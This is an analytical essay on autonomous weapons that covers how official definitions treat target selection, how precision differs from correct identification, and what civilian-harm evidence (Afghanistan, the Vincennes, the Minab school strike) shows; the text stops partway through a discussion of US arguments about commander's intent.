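# When a weapon selects its own target: precision, human intent and human dignity

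## What happens between the order and the strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means determining which particular object or person the weapon will attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Such weapons need not contain artificial intelligence, and some are old. Landmines fit the description, since nobody picks out the lorry or soldier that sets one off, and so do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a committee of the British House of Lords, describes a more mobile example, the Israeli Harpy, which flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then crashes into the source.

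*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2026) reports that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening. People disagree about that prospect. Some expect the weapons to hit a commander's intended targets more often than soldiers do, while others object to a machine deciding who dies, however accurate it is.

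Scholars were writing about the subject by the mid-2000s, but governments took it up between 2012 and 2014. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, asked states to suspend work on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. States debated his report at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. This was the first time they had discussed such weapons in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British non-profit group that scrutinises weapons. Government experts began meeting informally in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. A formal Group of Governmental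 Experts replaced the informal meetings in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which the United States submitted to the Geneva experts, argues that the key issue is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. On this view, weapons that work as intended let their users act on their intention to obey the law of war and spare civilians. An automatic function that takes control away from the operator may serve that intention better than the operator could.

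Heyns took the opposing view, telling the Human Rights Council that machines should not hold powers of life and death over humans because they "lack morality and mortality" (quoted in JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). In a letter to the American ambassador to the council, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked for a treaty under which only a human could decide to use lethal force against another human. Critics commonly add that a killing decided by a machine offends human dignity, the worth that every person has as a person.

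### From aim to impact

Suppose a human commander's aim is to keep enemy armour from crossing a river. The commander chooses a category of objects whose destruction would serve that aim, such as enemy tanks within five kilometres of the bridge. A person or a machine then searches for candidates and finds four tanks under some trees. One of the four becomes the target. A weapon flies to it and explodes.

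Even with the most autonomous weapons now under discussion, people make the early decisions. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, writes that humans will remain in a "wider loop", in which they program the goals and decide whether to activate the weapon, while the machine turns those goals into tasks and executes them. Critics accept that humans have this role, but object to what happens after activation.

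Machines already do much of the searching. A counter-battery radar, for instance, works out where incoming shells came from, and gunners use the result to aim their reply. Engagement can be automatic too, since software may time the shot or steer the weapon. The quarrel is mostly about the step in between, where four tanks become one target. (Selection can itself run through several stages, such as classifying, ranking and confirming.)

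Most drone strikes today still depend heavily on people. In Ukraine, a single small drone hitting one target takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. But software at headquarters can also combine the sensor feeds and assign targets before any drone takes off. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software once it can select and engage targets without an operator. If a person must approve each proposed target, that person still makes the selection, at least formally. But the United States conceded in 2018 that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any.

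### Who selects: the official definitions

The most widely used definitions come from the 2023 reissue of the US Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The 2012 text had "a human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the omission makes little difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. A weapon that an operator watches and can call off is still autonomous under this definition. People often describe such a weapon as having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop" (a human selects each target) or "out of the loop". Heyns doubted that supervision is always meaningful, since a machine may act in nanoseconds and on information that the supervisor cannot access in time.

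A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Pentagon still allows the weapon itself to track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to strike.

Whether an operator has made the required selection then depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The US Department of Defense means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. So an operator makes the required selection by ordering a strike on four particular tanks under some trees, but not by ordering a strike on any tank of that model.

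The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to draw in practice. Some missiles switch on their seekers only near the end of the flight and lock on to whatever they find there. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous if their crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view, so the label depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its design. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, gives the example of the Altius drone, which can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each strike. The analysis also describes a case that the directive's wording leaves open. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks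 have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a person selected them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which may address this.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It says explicitly that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target someone has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC and the Pentagon agree on this point even though they want very different rules.

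Britain long used a stricter test. Its 2017 doctrine required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Enemark reads as covering only highly sophisticated future AI. The Ministry of Defence could therefore truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the test was meant to allow this. They report that the ministry softened the wording in 2022, though not as far as the American version. The problem with the strict test is that it excludes the Harpy, even though no person chooses which radar a Harpy destroys.

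A drawback of the broad definition, which Lundgren and Wood also stress, is that it groups landmines, missile defences and armed drones together. The Pentagon avoids part of this problem by exempting mines from its directive. The definition's breadth helps with the question of who selects the target, though, because it keeps attention on the one feature these weapons share. According to the same paper, the Geneva experts have recently settled on similar wording.

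### Target profiles and terminal guidance

A weapon that selects its own target does so using a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. In practice, the profile is a set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as marking a target. For a military vehicle, it might combine a shape, a heat pattern and a speed; for a radar, it might be a type of radio emission. A mine's profile can be as crude as a weight.

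The profile stands in for the category that the commander had in mind, but the two may not cover the same objects. The commander means "enemy tank", while the weapon responds to readings that enemy tanks usually produce. Other objects may produce the same readings, and a disguised tank may not. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* calls the profile "a generalized approximation of a type of target", which seems right whatever one thinks of the weapons. The ICRC's conclusion elsewhere that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user, is more contentious. An American official would probably reply that the user triggered it by activating the weapon.

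Terminal guidance, a more modest capability, is onboard steering in the last stretch before impact. It matters because drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and most of them become scrap, as CSIS puts it, when they lose that link. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target and the drone can finish the approach without further instructions. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, flew the weapon most of the way and gave up control at the final dive, according to Just Security.

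### Three cases

In the chosen-vehicle case, a pilot watches the video from a drone, picks one vehicle and marks it. Jamming then breaks the radio link. The software keeps the marked vehicle in view, steers towards it and hits it. No human controls the drone at the moment of impact, but the pilot has selected the target, so the Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and it falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the tracking fails and the drone hits the car behind, the weapon has missed, because nobody gave it the task of choosing between the two.

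In the vehicle-search case, a commander chooses a type of military vehicle, an area and a search time, then sends a weapon to find and strike any vehicle of that type. The weapon selects the target, because which vehicle it destroys depends on what its sensors come across. The Harpy has done this with radars since the 1990s. It is less certain whether anyone does it with a wider range of targets. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can select and engage targets by itself. CSIS, however, writes that Russia has come closest to a drone that is autonomous from end to end, but that no one has fielded one yet. Vehicles usually have people in them, so a weapon that searches for vehicles will kill people, even though its target profile describes only a machine.

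The person-search case differs in that the weapon enters an area to find and strike any person who fits a target profile. The weapon again selects the target. The profile might be based on a way of moving or the outline of a known type of rifle. Reports of real use are thin and disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. The most similar weapon in wide use is the anti-personnel mine, although it stays in place until a victim triggers it.

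The cases follow a distinction in the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). Sometimes an operator has already chosen a target and uses autonomy to hit it more reliably. In the paper's example, a missile recognises the emissions of the air-defence battery it was fired at. At other times the weapon selects and engages targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. Examples are anti-tank mines in a mountain pass and a vehicle-mounted system that shoots down incoming rockets. The chosen-vehicle case belongs with the missile, and both search cases with the mines. The paper also discusses machines that only advise, which corresponds to the search for candidates. It does not separate weapons that look for vehicles from weapons that look for people. That division matters chiefly to critics, and the ICRC proposes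 to restrict the former and ban the latter.

### The rules that any attack must meet

All three strikes fall under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Under the rule of distinction, fighters may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect to gain. Under the rule of precautions in attack, they must take feasible steps, when planning and carrying out an attack, to reduce the risk to civilians and others whom the law protects. The law also forbids attacking a fighter who is out of the fight. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) lists who that is: anyone in the enemy's power, anyone left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone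 who has clearly shown an intention to surrender.

The United States and the ICRC agree that these duties bind the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself. When the user has to make the judgment varies from case to case. The pilot in the chosen-vehicle case judges one vehicle, seen on a screen moments before the strike. The commander in the vehicle-search case must judge in advance, without seeing any of the vehicles. American officials think this can be lawful, given a reliable weapon, a sound estimate of the risk to civilians and safeguards such as monitoring or self-destruction. In the ICRC's stricter view, the commander must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on place, time and type of target.

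The forecast is easier for a tank, which is a military objective by its nature and will normally still be one an hour later. A person's legal status can change in seconds. A soldier who fitted the target profile when the weapon was launched may be lying wounded or have his hands up when it arrives, and a weapon that detects only body shape and the outline of a rifle could miss the difference.

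## What precision measures, and the evidence that autonomy improves it

People use the word "precise" to mean at least four different things. A manufacturer could truthfully call a weapon precise because it strikes within centimetres of its aim point, even if it fails to detect that the soldier it hits has raised his hands.

In the narrowest sense, a precise weapon lands near its aim point. Engineers usually measure this by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of the weapons will land. It measures only distance from the aim point, regardless of what is there.

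People also call a weapon precise if it hits the object that someone aimed it at. For a bridge, this is nearly the same as hitting the right coordinates, but a bomb can land exactly on its coordinates and miss a lorry that drove off a minute earlier. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike the selected object. Terminal guidance improves this rate in the chosen-vehicle case.

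Correct identification is separate from accuracy. A missile that flies through the window of the wrong house has hit what its crew aimed at, but the crew has misidentified the target. Finally, a strike may count as precise because it does little harm around the target. That harm depends on the size of the warhead, the angle of attack, the buildings and who is nearby, so an accurate weapon with a large warhead can still kill people next door.

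The word "precision" best describes aiming and hitting. The dispute is easier to follow if identification and surrounding harm are named separately, because improving one of the three often leaves the others unchanged. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on the law of war, lists several ways attacks kill civilians. The attackers may foresee the deaths and accept them as proportionate. They may misidentify the target or fail to notice civilians within range of the blast, or the weapon may have effects that nobody expected, such as a secondary explosion. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which examines American counterterrorism strikes, adds the case of a civilian who enters the target area after the weapon has left the aircraft. Better aim does not directly prevent any of these deaths, but it may let the attacker use a smaller warhead, and a weapon that can break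 off its attack might spare the civilian who arrives late.

### What better aim does when identification is poor

Suppose that an army sends weapons to find and strike military vehicles, as in the vehicle-search case, in an area that holds 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military ones. (All these figures are invented.) The weapons therefore select 19 military and 8 civilian vehicles, so about 30% of their selections are wrong. This share is high despite the 2% mistake rate because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by twenty to one.

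In general, with M military vehicles, C civilian vehicles, a recognition rate s and a mistake rate f,

wrong share of selections = (C × f) / (M × s + C × f).

The formula does not include the hit rate. The average results below assume that one weapon flies at each selected vehicle and that a miss does no damage.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Mistake rate | Hit rate | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Wrong share of hits |
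|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 60% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 30% |
| 400 | 2% | 95% | 18.1 | 7.6 | 30% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 95% | 18.1 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 95% | 18.1 | 0.4 | 2% |

Raising the hit rate from 60% to 95% destroys about seven more military vehicles and about three more civilian ones, and leaves the civilian share of the hits unchanged. Better recognition of military vehicles hardly lowers that share. If the software found all 20 military vehicles, it would still select 8 civilian ones, which would be 29% of its selections. Cutting the rate at which it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones to 0.5% would lower the share more, as would using the weapons where there is little civilian traffic. In a city with 4,000 civilian vehicles, the original software would select 80 of them, and four in five of its selections would be wrong. A commander who does not know how much civilian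 traffic there is therefore learns little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure.

The same percentages apply to a single drone that destroys itself in its one attack. If it encounters the vehicles in random order and strikes the first that fits its target profile, it has a 30% chance of selecting a civilian vehicle.

Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread than this. If software mistakes one model of farm tractor for an armoured vehicle, it may do so every time, in every weapon that runs it. A district with many of those tractors would then suffer far more mistaken attacks than the average suggests.

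In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former legal adviser at the US State Department, gives a similar example. He imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. He thinks the risk seems unacceptable at first, given the modest value of one armoured vehicle, but that the commander can reduce it. The drone could fly only at night, when children are not on the buses, and stay at least 500 feet away from schools, where the buses are parked. These limits don't make the software better at recognising buses, so in the formula they lower C instead of f. They also require the commander to know where the schools are.

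### Evidence that guidance spares civilians

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva experts, makes the United States' official case for these benefits. It lists five ways autonomous functions could protect civilians. Weapons could disarm or destroy themselves when they no longer serve a purpose. Software could alert commanders to civilians they had overlooked, and it could forecast the effects of a strike more accurately. Automatic guidance could make weapons hit their targets more reliably, and robots and sensors could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence.

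The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route in the Vietnam War. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer misses presumably made people living nearby much safer, although the paper does not estimate how many lives were saved.

Accurate weapons can also carry less explosive. The paper describes the Small Diameter Bomb II, a weapon of about 200 pounds that uses radar and infrared sensors to find, classify and rank targets, and a missile called DAGR, designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within one metre of the target. Both were under development in 2018, so the paper could report only their design goals, not their performance in war. Another example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions, each using sensors to search for a tank or other armoured vehicle. Older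 cluster bombs scatter their contents over a whole area.

These examples support different claims. People could recognise the Thanh Hoa bridge without help, and a laser-guided bomb follows a spot of light that a person keeps on the target. The bridge is therefore good evidence that guidance improves precision, but not that machine selection does. The light warheads are evidence about harm around the target. The CBU-105 comes closest to the vehicle-search case because its munitions find vehicles for themselves, but the paper compares it with unguided munitions. Comparing it with a pilot who picks out each tank would be a harder and more relevant test. The United States' claim that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians" is plausible, but the evidence it gives is examples of accuracy rather than rates of civilian harm.

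The paper acknowledges that commanders may mistake civilians for fighters in good faith, particularly when an armed group hides among the population. American officials hoped that AI would help analysts get through hours of surveillance video. But this benefit does not require an autonomous weapon, because analysts can use such software to inform a person who selects the target.

More recent evidence comes from Ukraine. According to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Ukrainian drones routinely use software to recognise targets or help with navigation. The most widely quoted hit rates come from an earlier CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, published in March 2025. She estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. This is a broad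 estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, and some of the difference may come from better crews, newer drones or easier targets.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures only how often drones hit the chosen target. In the chosen-vehicle case, the operator has already decided that the vehicle is military, and the software helps the drone reach it. If the operator has marked an ambulance by mistake, the drone will hit that more often too. Civilians probably still benefit somewhat, because a crew that needs two drones instead of nine leaves fewer on the ground with live explosives. The size of this benefit depends on where the failed drones come down, which the success rate does not measure.

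### Mistaken identity

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, studied civilian casualties for the US military's Joint Staff. In JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which draws on four years of analysis, he distinguishes two main causes. Forces may harm civilians near a real enemy they are attacking, or they may mistake civilians for the enemy. American forces had worked hard on the first problem through technology and training. They had paid less attention to misidentification, although it was "the primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Weapon malfunctions were a much rarer cause than either.

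Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) quotes experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. This figure counts incidents, not deaths, so misidentification may account for more or less than half of civilian deaths. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* also reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, drawn from 20 years of military operations, and identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm.

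Many of the errors Lewis describes began when soldiers thought they were in danger. They shot a man at a checkpoint who had not responded to warnings, or called in an air strike on people digging beside a road. In July 2002, after aircraft had seen fire from the ground, an American gunship attacked what turned out to be a wedding party at Deh Rawud, in central Afghanistan. More accurate weapons would not have prevented these errors. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) states that a precision-guided munition "has no value in mitigating civilian harm" when the attacker has mistaken civilians for a military target.

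Afghanistan may be a poor basis for generalising, because the insurgents wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. JCOA describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as easier in this respect, because the Iraqi army had uniforms and military equipment and generally stayed away from civilian areas, although some Iraqi forces fought in civilian clothes. The main worry about civilian deaths in Iraq was hurried strikes on leaders in cities. A weapon that looks for armed men would face most of the same difficulties as a patrol in an Afghan village, but one that looks for tanks in open country would face fewer, so the Afghan share of misidentifications should not be applied to it.

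Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft, using military data from Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were "an order of magnitude" more likely to cause civilian casualties per engagement, according to Common Dreams (2013), citing the Guardian. A few weeks earlier, President Obama had said that conventional airpower was far less precise than drones and likely to kill more civilians. He may have been right that drones were more precise but wrong that they killed fewer civilians. The comparison is not evidence against autonomy itself, because human pilots flew these drones and human crews selected the targets. It may also reflect differences in the missions that commanders assigned to drones and crewed aircraft.

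Automatic systems have also made identification errors. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. In Crootof's account, the ship's combat system labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the label although other data contradicted it, such as the aircraft's size (a fighter is about half the size of an airliner). Crootof blames automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions even when their job is to check them.

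Similar accidents happened in the Iraq war of 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad, the Tornado did not return the radio signal that should have identified it as friendly, and the battery's crew fired. The interceptor accurately hit the aircraft that the system had misclassified. These accidents are also evidence that human control alone does not prevent such errors, since the people at the controls could have held their fire.

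Lewis and Ilachinski think software could still improve identification, and propose several uses for it. Software could detect people who walk into the target area while the crew is concentrating on the target. It could compare new images with those that planners used to estimate the likely harm, and it could recognise a red cross or a red crescent on a roof. It could also warn a crew that it is no longer tracking the vehicle it started with. That error is a real danger in the chosen-vehicle case, when two similar cars pass under a bridge and the tracker picks up the wrong one on the far side. The Australian armed forces have tested recognition of protected symbols in field experiments, but most of these ideas were still proposals in 2022. Lewis and Ilachinski also complain that armed forces buy precision weapons to hit military targets more effectively, and do not seek equipment for its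 benefits to civilians.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017, walls and new entrances separated it from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 show a football pitch and brightly painted walls.

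Two inquiries have looked into the strike. The Pentagon has not published its own, so most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials. They told the Los Angeles Times that the American targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The New York Times had earlier reported, according to Human Rights Watch, that officers worked out the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

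In September, a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had directed the missiles at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission called this reckless and concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It also gave a different account of the intelligence, in which the Americans had information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it adequately. The two accounts differ on why the Americans thought the building was a target, but in both, the missiles went where the Americans had sent them. The Minab strike was an identification error, and it may have been a success by the narrow standard of distance from the aim point.

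The anonymous officials say that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not publicly settled whether AI contributed to the attack. In October, its officials were planning to hold back the report on the attack until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

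Even in the officials' account, people trusted software to catch an error that other people had left in a database. Nobody has alleged that a weapon selected the school by itself. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomous weapons, but strong evidence against assuming that civilians are safe because a weapon is accurate. A missile able to recognise a playground might have turned away. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence on each target, and one person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. But a weapon that relied on a map of schools to avoid, like the drone in Trumbull's example, would not have avoided this one if its map had come from the same database.

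The officials also say that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made cuts of about 90% to several teams that worked on reducing civilian harm, and that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. The officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### More strikes

Precision may also change how many attacks an army makes. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander who has only a large bomb may have to spare a command post next to a block of flats. Once he has a missile with a 10-pound warhead, the strike may be lawful. Each strike does less harm, but people are now at risk in places the army would once have spared.

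Suppose an army kills 12 civilians in 100 strikes, and better weapons reduce that to 8 per 100. If the army still makes 100 strikes, four fewer civilians die. If it makes 150, it kills 12, as before, and if it makes more than 150, it kills more than it did with the old weapons. The army could therefore truthfully report fewer civilian deaths per strike while the total rose.

The United States argues that an army that hits more often needs fewer weapons for the same result, and the laser-guided bombs at Thanh Hoa spared aircrews further years of sorties. But a better hit rate may also make more targets worth attacking. Whether the army uses fewer weapons overall depends on how many targets it can find and how much ammunition it can afford.

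Crootof points out that AI can increase the number of targets each operator engages. Before the war with Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, and American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. These figures show that armies with good software and cheap drones strike very often, but not that precision was the reason. The US government had demanded an overwhelming attack on Iran, and Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so both would probably have struck as often as they could with whatever they had.

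The effect on civilians also depends on what the additional strikes replace. If 50 extra drone strikes replace an artillery barrage that would have killed 20 people, civilians are better off despite the increase in strikes. If the strikes hit targets that the army would otherwise have ignored, the deaths are additional. Those strikes may still bring a military advantage, perhaps even an earlier end to the war, but whether that could justify the deaths is a moral question that cannot be settled by counting casualties.

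### Compared with which human?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often point out that soldiers make mistakes too, as the attack on the wedding party at Deh Rawud shows. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a machine make none. But human error rates vary a great deal, so a machine may look better or worse depending on which soldiers it is compared with.

Lewis found that many misidentifications happen because soldiers believe they are under attack. A machine has no life to protect, so it can wait before firing. The United States makes a similar argument for robots in general, which let forces keep their distance from the enemy and so give them more time to check who is there before they shoot. This may be the most persuasive part of the American case because it addresses a common cause of error. However, it supports removing soldiers from danger, which remotely piloted drones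 also do. The drone crews in Lewis's Afghan data were in no danger, yet their strikes were more likely to harm civilians than strikes by crewed aircraft.

Soldiers can also improve. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009, commanders in Afghanistan issued stricter guidance on the use of force and changed the training. According to JCOA, civilian casualties from the international forces fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions and no increase in the forces' own losses. USIP's *Protecting Civilians Is a Crucial Policy for U.S. Military, Report Says* cites UN figures that show American and NATO forces were responsible for 39% of civilian deaths in 2008 and 9% in 2012, although troop numbers had risen. These are shares of all the civilian deaths that the UN counted, so part of the fall could come from more killing by the Taliban. Still, the soldiers of 2012 were probably harder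 to outperform than those of 2008, and a fair trial would compare the machine with well-trained soldiers who have good optics and time to look.

Another candidate is a person who uses the same software. In the invented example, the weapon selected 19 military and 8 civilian vehicles. Suppose a reviewer checks each selection and rejects six of the eight civilian vehicles but none of the military ones. Two of the remaining 21 selections are wrong, or about 10%, which is as good as cutting the software's mistake rate from 2% to 0.5%. The behavior of the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery suggests that reviewers are often less alert than this.

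Jamming complicates this comparison because it can make review impossible. The army must then choose between letting the weapon continue alone, attacking by some other means and holding fire. Using a weapon with a 2% mistake rate may well be more careful than shelling the whole wood where the vehicles are hiding, but it puts civilians at a risk they would not face if the army waited for a clear picture.

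The comparison also depends on what one counts. A person and a weapon might each mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the person can inspect 50 civilian vehicles in a shift and the weapon can inspect 400, the person makes one mistake and the weapon makes eight. Errors per vehicle inspected, errors per strike and total civilian deaths are all reasonable measures, and a weapon can match or beat a person on the first two while doing worse on the third.

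The comparison is even harder when a weapon searches for people, because a person's legal status changes more easily than a tank's. JCOA recommends long-range optics so that soldiers can tell a weapon from a long-handled tool, and a machine might do that better than a person can. But a man carrying a rifle may be a guard or a farmer, and a test that counted only how often the software spotted rifles would not record the error of mistaking him for a combatant.

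## What a commander intends when the weapon finds the target

No order covers everything that may happen in a battle. A commander therefore tells subordinates what an operation is for and what result he wants, which military doctrine calls the commander's intent. When events depart from the plan, subordinates use their own judgment to serve that intent. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, writes that officers must obey orders but may interpret them, and may deviate from a plan when they have to. She quotes the Prussian general Moltke, who thought that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt contrasts that plan with "mission orders", which set a goal and leave the method to the officer on the spot.

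The commander who wants to keep enemy armour from crossing a river might order a lieutenant to destroy any tanks near the bridge. If the lieutenant finds that the bridge has collapsed and the crews have abandoned their tanks, he will probably save his ammunition. If he finds no tanks but sees enemy engineers building a pontoon bridge upstream, he will attack the engineers or at least report them, although his orders didn't mention them. A weapon with a target profile for tanks would destroy the abandoned tanks in the first case and fly past the pontoon bridge in the second. It would work as designed both times without serving the commander's purpose.

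Designers can add conditions for situations they foresee, such as a check that the tank's engine is warm. The lieutenant has the advantage in situations nobody foresaw, though he can misjudge them. Nobody expects an artillery shell to understand what a battle is for, because the people who fire it supply the judgment. Software that matches a profile does not make a subordinate's judgments either, so someone else has to make them.

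### The American argument from intent

American officials usually use "intent" more narrowly, to mean that a weapon should strike what its users want it to strike, when they want it to. The United States builds an argument on this idea in its August 2018 paper, roughly as follows.

1. Commanders and operators intend to obey the law of war and to minimise harm to civilians.
2. A reliable weapon does what its commanders and operators intend.
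3. A weapon that selects its own targets can be reliable.
4. Such a weapon can therefore carry out their lawful intentions.

The paper cites the rules in Directive 3000.09 to show how a weapon becomes reliable. Engineers must test weapons under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Operators must be trained, and their controls must show what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Commanders must use each weapon as its testers and trainers assumed. The United States denies that the weapon itself must make legal judgments. A commander could confine it to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, or have it look for a signal that civilians rarely emit.

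The paper's most persuasive example is a US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system does what he wants. This shows that a person can have less control over a machine and still get more of what he intends. The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a commander's wish to destroy enemy tanks has many exceptions, while a pilot's wish not to hit the ground has almost none. The aircraft system also measures almost exactly what the pilot wants to avoid, whereas the weapon identifies tanks indirectly, by things like shape and heat.

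The premise about lawful intentions is an assumption about the army using the weapon, because a reliable weapon would carry out an order to attack a refugee convoy just as well. The American paper claims only that weapons "can" carry out lawful intentions, so its argument applies to armies that already want to obey the law.

The premise about reliability is more problematic, because "does what they intend" can mean two things. Engineers call a weapon reliable if it functions as they anticipated. A weapon that strikes every object matching its profile, and nothing else, is reliable in this sense. But it does what the commander intends only if he wanted all of those objects struck.

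### Targets that the commander did not know of

The March 2019 paper from the United States comes closer to this problem in its three scenarios. In one, the operator has already chosen the target and the missile homes in on it. American officials think the legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" missile, since the operator uses both in the same way. The added software would make the missile unlawful if it made the missile "inherently indiscriminate", meaning that nobody could use it without breaking the rules of distinction and proportionality.

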